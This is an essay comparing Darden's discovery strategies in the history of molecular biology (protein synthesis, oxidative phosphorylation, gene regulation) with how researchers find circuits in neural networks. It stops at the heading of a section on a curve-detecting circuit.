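# Discovery strategies from molecular biology applied to neural network circuits

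## Mechanisms, circuits and the three discovery strategies

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, and nobody writes down what those numbers do. To find out, researchers must investigate the trained network much as a biologist investigates a cell. They usually look for a circuit, a set of parts inside the network that together produce some behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name.

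Biologists have searched for hidden mechanisms for much longer than circuit researchers have, and philosophers have studied how they did it. Lindley Darden, a philosopher of biology at the University of Maryland, identified three reasoning strategies in past discoveries. A scientist can take a type of mechanism that the field already knows and look for the parts that fit it (schema instantiation), build a hypothesis out of familiar components (modular subassembly), or start from one known stage and infer the stage before or after it (forward and backward chaining). Circuit researchers appear to work in much the same way. How close the similarity is, and whether a known pattern saves them work or leads them to overlook something, depends on the details of particular searches. Answering these questions requires some vocabulary from each field.

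### Mechanisms and schemas

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up condition to a finishing condition. Entities are things, such as proteins or ions, and activities are what they do, such as binding, repelling or rotating.

One example from Machamer and colleagues is the channel that lets sodium into a nerve cell. The channel starts shut, and a corkscrew-shaped stretch of its protein carries evenly spaced positive charges. An electrical change spreads along the cell membrane and repels those charges. The corkscrew rotates and opens a pore, the protein bends, and hairpin-shaped loops move into the pore, where their own pattern of charges makes the channel selective for sodium. Sodium ions flow in and make the cell's interior less negative. Each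 step brings about the next, and Machamer and colleagues call this productive continuity. When a mechanism is written as A → B → C, the arrows represent this continuity. An arrow that nobody can explain as a definite activity marks a gap in the explanation.

Entities and activities also constrain each other. Electrical repulsion requires charges, so a biologist who knows that repulsion happens at some stage can look for something charged. A biologist who has found a row of charges can likewise guess what it might do. Much of the reasoning in Darden's strategies relies on these constraints.

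Every explanation stops at some level of detail. Molecular biologists stop at molecules and ions and rarely go down to quantum mechanics. Interpretability researchers have not agreed on a level. Some describe a network in terms of large components, others in terms of single neurons or of features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a recognizable concept. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts, and would judge a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

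A mechanism schema is an abstract description of a type of mechanism, with places that a scientist fills in for a particular case. The usual example is James Watson's diagram of the central dogma of molecular biology, DNA → RNA → protein. Filling in a particular DNA sequence gives the order of amino acids in a particular protein. Biologists use schemas to make predictions and design experiments. When a prediction fails, they can try to find the faulty stage of the schema and change only that stage.

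A schema can be abstract without holding widely. In some RNA viruses the schema for making a protein is RNA → protein, and in retroviruses it is RNA → DNA → RNA → protein. Both are as abstract as Watson's diagram, yet they hold in far fewer cases. Similarly, a pattern found in one small language model can look general merely because its description leaves out the details.

### Three ways to construct a hypothesis

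Darden (2002), in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*, treats discovery as a cycle in which scientists construct, evaluate and revise a hypothesis, usually many times. Her three strategies are all for constructing hypotheses. They help a scientist arrive at a plausible mechanism, but they don't show that it is the real one.

In schema instantiation, a scientist starts with an abstract framework and makes it more specific, often a piece at a time. For example, in the selection schema, variants arise, something challenges them, and some variants benefit more than others. Scientists have filled in these roles differently to get natural selection in evolutionary biology and the clonal selection theory in immunology, which explains how the body comes to produce the antibodies it needs.

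Scientists can get a schema by removing details from an older theory, borrowing one from a neighbouring field, or sketching the roles they expect to be filled. Darden cites Kevin Dunbar, who studied reasoning in molecular biology laboratories and found that researchers used close analogies in their work and kept distant ones for emphasising a point or teaching new staff. An empty role in a schema helps scientists see where to look next. The greater danger is a schema that omits a role altogether. For example, biochemists who approached protein synthesis with a standard chemical-reaction schema had no place in it for nucleic acids.

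Modular subassembly builds a candidate mechanism from smaller pieces. The scientist supposes that the mechanism consists of known modules, or known types of module, and strings them together. This assumption is reasonable in biology because evolution often copies and modifies existing parts. Reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, became a known module after its discovery in 1970, and it explains how retroviruses copy their RNA into a host's DNA.

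Reverse transcriptase later became part of a hypothesis that failed. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues claimed that bacteria could produce more of the mutations they needed when the environment challenged them, and one mechanism they proposed relied on the enzyme. The bacteria would make variant RNAs, somehow monitor which of them succeeded, and copy the successful one back into DNA. Using a familiar module made the hypothesis easy to build but did not make it true. Nobody ever found anything that could do the monitoring, and later work disproved the proposal.

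Forward and backward chaining work at a finer grain, on single entities and activities. Watson and Crick chained forward in 1953 when they inferred from the pairing of bases in the double helix how DNA might copy itself. The helix could open, and each strand could then attract its complement. Biochemists chained backward when they reasoned that the strong bonds in a finished protein take energy to form, and so looked for a high-energy intermediate in the step before. A scientist with no overall schema and no familiar modules can still use chaining if they know, or can guess, something about a single stage.

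"Backward chaining" has another meaning in AI. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) uses it for an algorithm that runs inside a network trained on a symbolic reasoning task. The algorithm starts at the goal and climbs a tree toward the starting point, one level per layer. Darden uses the term for a strategy researchers use to look for a mechanism, not for part of the mechanism itself.

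### Hindsight and history

Darden calls her strategies "compiled hindsight". She extracted them from historical cases and says scientists could have used them, whether or not they did. She also calls them advisory, meaning that they neither describe what scientists did nor prescribe what scientists must do. She does not claim that the list is complete, or that any one of the three will help in every case.

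"Does interpretability research follow these strategies?" can therefore mean two things. It can be about which idea particular researchers had first, what they knew when they had it, and what they inferred from what. It can also be about whether someone with the knowledge of the time could have reached the same circuit by using the strategies.

Laboratory notes, dated drafts, participants' recollections and, where the searcher was software, complete logs all bear on the historical question. Published papers are weaker evidence because authors arrange results for the reader's convenience. A paper that works back from a network's output may describe a search that actually started in the middle. Papers that describe their false starts are stronger evidence. Darden applies the stricter standard to Francis Crick's famous comparison of the ribosome, the particle that assembles proteins, to the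 reading head of a tape recorder. Crick made the comparison later, and Darden says that no evidence connects it with the discovery, although it fits so well that one could easily take it for the source of the idea.

A reconstruction needs support of another kind. The schema or module must have been known before the search began, and each inference must be justified by what people knew at the time. A good fit with the finished mechanism is not enough, because anyone who knows a mechanism's ordered stages can recount them backwards. The reconstruction is more convincing if the strategy could have failed, as it did in Darden's main case. Reasoning back from proteins to free amino acids gave no hint of RNA, which researchers found unexpectedly in the laboratory.

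### How a transformer computes

Most circuit research now concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe these vectors as a residual stream, a shared channel from which every component reads and to which it adds its result. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes, apart from a rescaling step:

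h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ to the next layer. Attn stands for the layer's attention heads and MLP for its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP block.

An attention head moves information from some positions in the text to others. At each position it computes three short vectors from the stream, which researchers call the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it can draw on, and gives more weight to those that match better. The weight that position t gives to position t′ is

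softmax(q(t) · k(t′) / √d)

where q and k are the query and key vectors, d is their length, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the values in proportion to these weights and writes the result into the stream at position t.

An MLP block applies the same nonlinear transformation to each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. Researchers have often found that MLP blocks retrieve stored facts. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

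Every component adds to the stream, so the final stream equals the starting vectors plus everything the heads and blocks wrote. Researchers can therefore calculate how much one head contributed directly to the score of one word. The rescaling step complicates the sum, but researchers can treat it as fixed for a given input. The computations are harder to separate, because a late head reads what earlier components have written.

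### Circuits and the experiments that find them

A circuit is a subgraph of this computation whose nodes are heads, MLP blocks or features and whose edges are the flows of information between them. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) requires the subgraph to be sufficient to produce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues require only that its parts jointly contribute to the behaviour, so an incomplete circuit can meet their definition but not the stricter one. They treat the circuit as a description of the underlying mechanism. Faithfulness is how well a proposed circuit matches what the network does.

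A made-up example shows how the experiments work. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and two components are mainly responsible. An attention head moves the information "France" from that word's position to the last position, and a later MLP block turns it into "Paris". The researchers measure success as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", which is 4 in this example.

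To ablate the head, researchers replace its output with zeros, or with its average output over many prompts, and run the model again. If the difference drops from 4 to 1, the head matters to the answer, but the result doesn't show why. The head might carry the name of the country, or only the information that the question asks for a capital.

Activation patching can distinguish between these. On a second prompt, "The capital of Italy is", the difference is −4. The researchers run the Italian prompt again, but replace the head's output with its output on the French prompt. If the difference rises from −4 to 2, the replacement has restored 6 of the 8 points that separate the two prompts. Both prompts ask for a capital, so the information in the head's output must depend on the country.

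A weak ablation effect is harder to interpret than a strong one because other components sometimes take over from the ablated one, which researchers call the hydra effect. A component may therefore have been contributing even if ablating it changes little.

Biologists run comparable experiments when they remove a component to see what the mechanism does without it, or stimulate one to see whether that drives the mechanism. The 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) classes such experiments as evaluation and Darden's strategies as construction. The boundary between evaluation and construction is less clear in circuit research, because the same experiments often supply the hypothesis. In the usual manual workflow, as *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024) describes it, researchers choose a behaviour, build a dataset that elicits it and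 pick a metric. They next decide which parts of the model to consider, and then run experiments to prune components and connections.

The pruning has become more automatic over time. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), researchers began with manual activation patching and refined it into path patching, which follows an effect along particular connections. They then wrote programs that search the whole graph. Because running thousands of interventions takes a lot of compute, they also developed attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients.

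A program of this kind needs no prior idea of how the circuit works, and it doesn't fit neatly into any of Darden's strategies. In terms of A → B → C, the search finds the arrows but not the activity each arrow stands for. By the standard of productive continuity, this leaves a gap that somebody has to fill by working out what the parts do.

In principle, chaining suits transformers well. In the French prompt, an MLP block that raises the logit for "Paris" at the last position can use only information already at that position. The token there is "is", so an attention head must have brought the information about France from another position. The biochemists reasoned about high-energy intermediates in the same way, using what happens at one stage to limit what could have come before it. Circuit researchers, though, can often skip this inference by patching the earlier heads one at a time and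 seeing which of them change the answer. This search also works backward, but measurement replaces much of the reasoning in Darden's examples, so whether to call it backward chaining is partly a matter of taste.

### What philosophers have already proposed

Most philosophical advice to interpretability researchers draws on a related part of the same literature. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should investigate complex AI systems the way life scientists investigate organisms, using coordinated discovery strategies. They object that the usual tools of explainable AI each answer a narrow question, such as which inputs influenced a given decision, and that these answers together do not explain how the system works.

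Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Sticking a label with the word "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not predicted this error, and a tool that highlighted the label would not have explained it. Researchers could explain the error once they found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words.

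Kästner and Crook concentrate on decomposition, localization and recomposition. Decomposition means breaking a phenomenon into sub-functions, and localization means assigning each sub-function to a part of the system. Recomposition means rebuilding the system from what researchers have learned, which also lets them check whether they divided it correctly. The first two strategies come from *Discovering Complexity* (1993) by the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza 2026) recommends the same three but treats recomposition as optional. Its main example, a curve-detecting circuit in an image classifier, is also Kästner and Crook's main example.

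Rabiza also addresses the objection that neural networks are not mechanisms. Strict mechanists want an explanation to include every causally relevant part, and a network is a mathematical object whose description leaves out the hardware it runs on. Rabiza replies that such an account is a mechanism sketch, which deliberately omits physical detail, and that a sketch is enough to explain how the model computes. This reply seems adequate for circuits, since people who ask why a model answered "Paris" rarely want an explanation of the hardware. Rabiza concedes a more serious difficulty, that large networks may not divide cleanly into parts. If each component's behaviour depends heavily on many others, decomposition may succeed only on toy models and small subsystems.

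Kästner and Crook admit that research into the mechanisms of neural networks is slow and expensive, and they hope that insights about one language model will carry over to others. There is some support for this hope. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* cites evidence that similar circuits recur across models of different sizes, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the field's aim as reverse-engineering networks into features and "reusable" circuits. If parts do recur, researchers have a reason to apply modular subassembly to neural networks, much as evolution gives biologists a reason to use it.

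Darden's strategies address where a researcher gets the idea for a particular decomposition, which decomposition and localization leave open. A researcher who instantiates a schema borrows its decomposition and mainly has localization left to do. This saves work, but it can also mislead, because a researcher looking for parts to fill given roles may overlook a part whose role is not in the schema.

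The closest anyone has come to applying Darden's work to circuits seems to be a footnote in which Williams and colleagues point interpretability researchers to her and Craver's accounts of discovery strategies. They think these accounts could help the researchers understand their own toolkit and perhaps suggest new methods, but they do not try the strategies on a circuit. No study that tests all three strategies by name on circuit searches has turned up, though one may well exist because the literature is so scattered. The matching of strategies to cases in the sections below is therefore new and has not been independently checked, and a careful reader could assign some of the searches differently.

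Disagreements are most likely over whether a pattern is a schema or a module. Here a known pattern counts as a schema if it covers the whole route from input to output, and as a module if it covers only part of it. Darden makes roughly the same distinction, but she also shows why it will not always hold. Once biologists had worked out DNA → RNA → protein, that entire schema could serve as a module in a larger mechanism.

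## Two searches in biology: protein synthesis and oxidative phosphorylation

Cells build proteins by joining amino acids into chains. They also make ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for most of their work, by adding a phosphate to a smaller molecule, ADP. In 1950 biochemists could not explain how cells built proteins or how they made most of their ATP. They approached both problems with the same schema, in which the cell uses energy to form an unstable high-energy compound that then reacts to give the product. They found the compound for protein synthesis within a few years, but they spent about two decades looking for one in ATP synthesis before learning that it does not exist.

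### Backward from the finished protein

In the 1940s, the leading idea about protein synthesis was that it was digestion in reverse. Biochemists knew of enzymes that cut proteins into amino acids, and Max Bergmann, Joseph Fruton and others thought cells might build proteins by running the same kind of reaction backward. Rheinberger's *A Brief History of Protein Biosynthesis and Ribosome Research* recounts that this idea was hard to reconcile with Henry Borsook's measurements at Caltech. Joining two amino acids takes energy, and digestion in reverse had no obvious source for it. The measurements pointed to an earlier step in which the cell activates each amino acid, and Fritz Lipmann had already speculated that a high-energy phosphate was involved.

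This inference, from the strong bonds in a protein back to a high-energy intermediate, is Darden's main example of backward chaining. Darden, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *The Product Guides the Process*, call a clue of this kind an activity signature, meaning a property of a later stage that shows what sort of activity produced it. Biochemists also had a schema ready for the intermediate, because they already explained other energy-consuming syntheses in this way:

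reactants + energy → high-energy intermediate → product

with enzymes catalysing each step. Chaining and schema instantiation suggested the same thing here, and it is hard to say which of them did more of the work.

Paul Zamecnik's group at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston tested the idea with radioactive amino acids, which had become available after the Second World War. The group added them to slices of rat liver to see whether the radioactivity ended up in protein. When they also added dinitrophenol, a chemical that stops cells from forming phosphate bonds, the slices stopped taking up amino acids. This suggested that protein synthesis runs on phosphate energy, as Lipmann had assumed, but the group could learn little more from whole slices.

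They spent 1948 to 1951 getting the reaction to work in a test tube of broken liver cells. They then separated the mixture in a centrifuge. No fraction carried out the reaction alone, but the recombined fractions did. By 1953 a faster centrifuge had let them reduce the system to two fractions and a supply of ATP. One fraction consisted of small particles called microsomes, which biochemists renamed ribosomes after learning to purify them. The other was the liquid left over.

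Mahlon Hoagland joined the group at the end of 1953, after a year in Lipmann's laboratory, and brought a technique that used radioactive phosphate. If enzymes use ATP to activate amino acids, and the reaction can run backward, radioactive phosphate in the mixture should turn up in ATP when amino acids are present. This test and another with hydroxylamine indicated that ATP activates amino acids. The group had known the leftover liquid only by how they prepared it, but now they saw it as a set of activating enzymes. Other laboratories soon reported similar reactions in yeast and bacteria.

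By then the schema had given the group something definite to look for, and they had found it. Late in 1955, Zamecnik found something he wasn't looking for. Other researchers had evidence that cells make RNA and protein together, so he tested whether his preparation was making RNA. He gave one mixture radioactive ATP and a parallel mixture ordinary ATP and radioactive leucine, an amino acid. According to his notebook, the leucine had become attached to RNA. This RNA came from the leftover liquid, and biochemists called it soluble RNA.

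Neither backward chaining nor the reaction schema had led biochemists to expect an RNA intermediate. As Darden explains, nucleic acids put the amino acids in the right order without being reactants or products, so they fitted none of the schema's roles. According to Rheinberger's history, however, biochemists did expect RNA to matter. Two groups had linked RNA with protein production around 1940, and by 1955 most researchers assumed that the RNA in microsomes served as a template on which amino acids lined up. But they could not explain how the template and the chemical reaction fitted together, and they did not expect a second RNA that carried the amino acids.

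### Forward from DNA

Molecular biologists were working on the same mechanism, starting from DNA. In 1952 James Watson sketched a mechanism leading from DNA to protein, with an unknown middle stage in which RNA carried the pattern of bases to the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. The sketch included almost no chemistry, but it had the role that the biochemists' schema lacked.

The double helix of 1953 gave molecular biologists a definite structure to reason from, but they reached different conclusions. George Gamow started from its shape and proposed that amino acids fit into holes in the helix. Francis Crick started from the way its bases pair. He proposed that each amino acid attaches to an adaptor made of nucleic acid, whose bases then pair with matching bases on a template. Both relied on real properties of DNA, since a suitable shape allows molecules to dock and suitable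 charges allow them to form hydrogen bonds. Forward chaining from the structure narrowed the options, but it did not show which of these activities the cell uses to order amino acids.

Stegmann (2016), in *‘Genetic Coding’ Reconsidered*, argues from published and unpublished sources of the 1950s that scientists' use of the word "code" was equally tentative. They used it for sketches of how nucleic acids might put amino acids in order. The sketches described ordinary molecular parts and processes in varying detail and explained how the ordering could work.

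Crick did not at first think his adaptor idea important enough to publish. It became famous only after others connected it with soluble RNA, so it is easy to exaggerate how much the idea guided the search. In an experiment unrelated to adaptors, Zamecnik found an RNA that carries amino acids.

### Meeting in the middle

Soluble RNA did what Crick had proposed an adaptor would do, and researchers soon treated the two as the same thing. Richard Schweet suggested its current name, transfer RNA. It connected the biochemists' chain, which ran from protein back to activated amino acids, with the molecular biologists' chain, which ran forward from DNA. This answered at least part of what was still unknown in 1950, when Zamecnik and a colleague summarized the field. Zamecnik recalled in *An Historical Account of Protein Synthesis, with Current Overtones* that they ended the summary with a Robert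 Frost couplet about people who dance in a ring around a secret that "sits in the middle and knows".

Darden and Craver (2002), in *Strategies in the interfield discovery of the mechanism of protein synthesis*, describe the episode as combining schema instantiation with forward chaining and backtracking (their term at the time for backward chaining). This description fits the discovery of transfer RNA well, but is less accurate for messenger RNA, which carries the order of the bases from the DNA to the ribosome.

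By the late 1950s biologists had a schema that placed RNA between DNA and protein. Because the ribosome was full of RNA, they assumed that the ribosome's own RNA was the template. Researchers who worked on animal cells saw the ribosome as a stable factory that already contained a copy of its instructions. Watson and others also expected the ribosome to be built like an RNA virus, with a strand of RNA inside a coat of identical proteins. Rheinberger comments that this comparison did not help the idea of messenger RNA emerge. It also made it harder to see that the ribosome is an asymmetric particle made of many different proteins.

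The correction came from work on gene regulation. In Paris, François Jacob, Jacques Monod and Arthur Pardee studied how the bacterium *E. coli* switches on the genes it needs to digest lactose. Their experiments suggested that a short-lived intermediate carries instructions from the genes. Jacob and Sydney Brenner connected this intermediate with a short-lived RNA that other researchers had seen in bacteria infected by a virus. With Matthew Meselson, they grew bacteria on heavy isotopes, which made the ribosomes heavier than normal, and then infected the bacteria in the presence of radioactive isotopes. The new, radioactive viral RNA attached to the old, heavy ribosomes. The instructions were therefore separate from the ribosome, and an existing ribosome could take up new ones.

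Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They still assumed that the ribosome's own RNA was the template. They let a bacterial extract run until it stopped making protein and then added various RNAs to it. An artificial RNA with only one kind of base produced a protein with only one kind of amino acid, which gave them the first word of the genetic code. Hoagland had hoped to read the code from transfer RNA, but this failed because all transfer RNAs turned out to end in the same three bases where the amino acid attaches.

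The two schemas therefore caused different problems. The biochemists' schema was missing a role, whereas DNA → RNA → protein included the role but researchers had given it to the wrong molecule. The second problem was probably harder to notice because the schema had no visible gap.

### The missing intermediate

Cells make most of their ATP by oxidative phosphorylation, which uses energy from oxidising food to attach phosphate to ADP. This happens in compartments of the cell called mitochondria, where enzymes pass electrons along a chain to oxygen, releasing energy on the way. By the end of the 1950s biochemists knew a good deal about respiration, but not how cells used the energy it released to make ATP.

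They did know how glycolysis, the early breakdown of sugar, makes its smaller share of ATP. There an oxidation produces a compound with a high-energy phosphate, which the compound then passes to ADP. In 1953 the biochemist E. C. Slater proposed that respiration works similarly, through an unidentified compound X:

ADP + P~X → ATP + X

The wavy line marks the high-energy bond. Brown and Simcock (2011) recall that biochemists called the intermediate "squiggle P" and that many of them looked for it. *The oxidative phosphorylation controversy in the light of epistemic complexity* (Scorzato, 2026, an unreviewed preprint) reports that the historian Douglas Allchin counted at least seventeen published claims to have isolated X between 1956 and 1972, none of which survived closer inspection.

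Slater's proposal was a reasonable way to fill in a good schema. Glycolysis takes place in the same cells and also uses the energy of an oxidation to produce ATP. Nothing known in 1953 made X a worse guess than activated amino acids, and Hoagland did not publish his evidence for those until 1955.

### Mitchell's proton gradient

In 1961 Peter Mitchell, a biochemist at the University of Edinburgh, proposed that there was no X. In his account, the enzymes of respiration sit in the mitochondrial membrane in a fixed orientation. As they pass electrons along, they leave more hydrogen ions, or protons, on one side of the membrane than the other. The membrane lets few ions through, so the difference builds up. Another enzyme in the membrane, ATPase, can split ATP into ADP and phosphate. Mitchell thought the proton difference drives this enzyme in reverse, so that it makes ATP.

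He could work out whether the gradient would supply enough energy. At the acidity and phosphate level of a cell, he estimated that the balance between ATP and ADP at equilibrium is roughly

[ATP] / [ADP] ≈ 10⁻⁷ × [H⁺]in / [H⁺]out

where [H⁺] is an effective concentration that also takes account of any voltage across the membrane. For equal amounts of ATP and ADP, the ratio of protons inside to protons outside has to be ten million. Each unit of difference in pH supplies a factor of ten, and so does each 60 millivolts of voltage. A difference of two pH units and 300 millivolts would therefore be enough, and so would 420 millivolts with no difference in pH. Passing electrons from succinate, one of the cell's fuels, to oxygen makes about 750 millivolts available. None of this showed that cells use a gradient, but it did show that the energy was sufficient.

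In the 1961 version of his theory, Mitchell proposed that protons build up inside the mitochondrion, but he and Jennifer Moyle later found that mitochondria eject them. He could reverse the gradient and keep the rest of the theory.

Mitchell built much of his proposal from existing knowledge. Biochemists already knew ATPase as an enzyme that breaks ATP down, and the idea that respiration separates charges across a membrane was more than twenty years old. Mitchell himself worked on how cells move chemicals through membranes. *Discovery of causal mechanisms* (Scholl and Nickelsen, 2014) examines the origins of his theory and says that discoveries like this one involved transferring, recombining and reversing earlier knowledge. Mitchell transferred a way of thinking from membrane transport, combined charge separation with ATPase, and proposed that ATPase could run in reverse to make ATP.

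This looks mostly like what Darden calls modular subassembly, but her list has no separate strategy for reversal. Bergmann and Fruton had also reversed a known reaction, without success, so reversal is no more reliable than her other strategies. Scholl and Nickelsen also complain that writers on mechanism discovery pay too little attention to combinatorial search, in which a scientist combines known parts to lay out and explore the possible mechanisms. Combinatorial search makes Mitchell's originality easier to understand, because even an unfamiliar mechanism can come from familiar parts, but it does not explain why he tried this combination and others did not.

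### Why the failures did not settle the matter

Mitchell had listed several difficulties for the chemical schema when he made his proposal. Nobody could identify the intermediates. ATP synthesis seemed to need membranes, and nobody knew why. Chemicals called uncouplers, including the dinitrophenol that Zamecnik's group had used, stopped ATP synthesis although they had no obvious chemical feature in common. His contemporaries generally knew about these difficulties but treated membrane structure as modifying an essentially chemical process.

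For years his opponents could explain his new results in the same way. Scorzato, who draws on the philosopher Marcel Weber's history of the controversy, goes through the main ones:

| Finding | Mitchell's explanation | Opponents' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plants, make ATP in the dark when given an artificial proton gradient | A gradient can drive ATP synthesis | This may be a side effect and not the normal mechanism |
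| Mitochondria eject protons during respiration | Respiration builds up the gradient | The chemical intermediate powers the ejection |
| Uncouplers make membranes leak protons | The gradient collapses | Uncouplers destroy the intermediate |
| ATP synthesis requires an intact membrane | A broken membrane cannot hold a gradient | The enzymes may need the membrane for support |

None of these replies was absurd. The first finding, by Jagendorf and Uribe in 1966, impressed people most and led them to take the theory seriously, but it showed that a gradient can drive ATP synthesis, not that cells normally make ATP that way. Weber thought both theories needed extra assumptions to explain the uncoupler result, so it did little to decide between them.

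The failed searches were even weaker evidence, because a high-energy intermediate would probably be unstable and scarce, and a biochemist who failed to isolate it could reasonably blame the method. The seventeen mistaken claims may also have prolonged the search, since each made success look close until someone checked it.

There was also no obviously better theory to move to. Slater's 1971 review listed eight problems for each side. There was no evidence for the chemical intermediates in resting mitochondria. By his account, Mitchell's theory needed 370 millivolts across the membrane, which nobody had seen in a natural or artificial membrane, and some uncouplers did not conduct protons at all. Slater was a party to the dispute, so his list is not neutral, but it shows that a well-informed biochemist could still regard the two theories as comparably incomplete ten years after Mitchell's proposal.

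In 1971 Efraim Racker and a colleague put purified ATPase and respiratory enzymes into artificial membrane bubbles, and the bubbles made ATP. This was good evidence that they had the right parts, but the respiratory enzymes could still have been making X, the proposed chemical intermediate. In 1974 Racker and Walther Stoeckenius replaced the respiratory enzymes with bacteriorhodopsin, a bacterial protein that pumps protons when light falls on it. The bubbles still made ATP. Respiration could not have produced a chemical intermediate in them, so a proton gradient was enough.

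### How historians explain the delay

*The Super Bowl and the Ox-Phos Controversy* (Allchin, 1994) opens with a "scoreboard" from Racker's 1970 review, which compared the two hypotheses on the experimental evidence. Allchin objects to treating such disputes as contests that one side must win outright. According to Scorzato, Allchin holds that the original theories split into several, each with its own area of application, and later argued that the participants could not agree on what counted as an anomaly. If so, the failure to find X counted for little because the participants shared no rule for how much it should count.

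Weber agrees that the two sides understood some terms differently, but he thinks they could still compare the theories. The main question, in his account, was whether Mitchell's mechanism was sufficient to produce ATP, and biochemists thought the proper test was to rebuild the process from purified parts. Nobody had managed this before Racker's experiments.

Scorzato thinks a more general rule explains the outcome. Scientists eventually prefer the theory that explains the same results more concisely. Defenders can save any theory from a bad result by adding an assumption, but each addition makes the theory longer, so every failed search for X counted slightly against Slater's theory. He objects to Allchin that nobody seems to have used Slater's theory after 1974. He objects to Weber that a rule about rebuilding processes in test tubes applies only to a few parts of biology and cannot explain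 why scientists in other fields were convinced. He thinks Scholl and Nickelsen still have to explain what makes a discovery strategy efficient, if it is not a tendency to lead to the truth.

Scorzato's explanation is attractive but hard to test, because he rated the assumptions as small ("S") or medium ("M") already knowing which theory had won. Weber's explanation matches the timing better, since the dispute ended soon after a positive demonstration and not after any particular failure. Allchin also has a point that the dispute did not end cleanly. Mitchell wrote in his Nobel lecture that his theory had won acceptance "at the physiological level, even if not at the biochemical level". The gradient was well established, but the details of how enzymes create and use it were not. That leaves room for disagreement about the mechanism, though it does not restore the case for X.

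### Two more borrowed ideas

The lactose experiments in Paris gave molecular biologists a schema for gene regulation as well as a clue to messenger RNA. In the schema, a repressor keeps the genes for certain enzymes switched off until a sugar removes it. If the repressor's gene is missing, the bacterium makes the enzymes all the time.

Ellis Englesberg studied the genes that let *E. coli* digest arabinose, another sugar, and reported the opposite pattern in 1965. Bacteria without a working copy of the regulatory gene *araC* could not make the enzymes even when arabinose was present. He concluded that the product of *araC* switches the genes on, and called this positive control. By later accounts, many molecular biologists resisted the idea for years. They could fit his result into the accepted schema by supposing that *araC* blocks a second, unseen repressor, so that losing *araC* would leave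 the genes switched off. Test-tube experiments in the early 1970s supported Englesberg by showing that the *araC* protein itself activates the genes. The same protein also represses the genes when there is no arabinose, so the sceptics were partly right.

Englesberg's critics invoked the second repressor in roughly the way Mitchell's critics invoked the unstable X. It was a possible part that nobody had observed, and it appealed to them mainly because the familiar schema required it.

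Reverse transcriptase caused a different kind of problem in the 1988 proposal for directed mutation, in which bacteria write successful RNA variants back into their DNA. Darden calls mechanisms of this type instructive, because the environment in effect determines which change the organism makes. In a selective mechanism, variants arise first and the environment then favours some of them. An instructive mechanism needs a part that receives the instruction, a part that responds to it suitably and a part that changes the genetic material. Reverse transcriptase could do only the last of these, but it made the proposal more plausible than earlier ones of its type. After refuting the proposal, researchers continued to look for mechanisms of directed mutation that did not use the enzyme.

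A decade later, Edward Steele and colleagues used the same module in a proposal about immunity. They suggested that viruses native to the body pick up RNA copies of successful antibody genes, carry them to the cells that produce eggs and sperm, and copy them into the DNA there. Darden calls this "a wild idea" and notes that little evidence supported it. She argues that a new module lets people imagine more mechanisms, most of which will be wrong.

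### When reuse helped

Darden reports that the analogies Kevin Dunbar observed in molecular biology laboratories were either local, to similar mechanisms in the same field, or regional, to mechanisms in neighbouring fields. If scientists seldom use distant analogies, then most of the analogies that mislead them, like most of those that help them, must be near ones.

The cases here are consistent with Dunbar's findings. Slater's analogy with glycolysis was about as local as an analogy can be, and it failed. Mitchell's came from membrane transport, a neighbouring field, and it succeeded. The comparison between ribosomes and viruses was also close, but it hindered research on protein synthesis. Closeness may make an idea easier to think of and test, but it is a poor guide to whether the idea is right.

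The experiments seem to have made more difference. Zamecnik's group had a test-tube system that incorporated amino acids into protein, so it had to contain every part needed to do so, including parts missing from their schema. The unexpected RNA was already in the tube, and one parallel experiment with radioactive leucine was enough to reveal it. Biochemists who hunted for X had no comparable system. The usual way to find a compound is to break cells open and purify the contents, but breaking the membrane destroys the gradient. Searching for the compound their schema predicted therefore tended to remove the gradient, which the schema left out. This explanation relies on hindsight, but it fits with how quickly the dispute ended once Racker had a working system of his own.

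Hoagland looked for an activated amino acid and found it, so his group could move on. X stayed missing for two decades, and the monitor in the directed mutation proposal never had a candidate. An empty role in a schema is useful while it leads researchers to an experiment that could show the schema is wrong. It becomes a liability when every failed experiment leads only to a new description of the missing part, as when biochemists described X as more elusive or Englesberg's critics added a second repressor.

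A schema can be wrong even when every role in it is filled. Biologists had assigned the role of messenger to the ribosome's RNA, so looking for gaps could not have revealed the error. Jacob, Brenner and Meselson found it by separating old ribosomes from new instructions, which normally occur together, and checking which of them determined the protein.

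## The curve-detecting circuit in an image classifier

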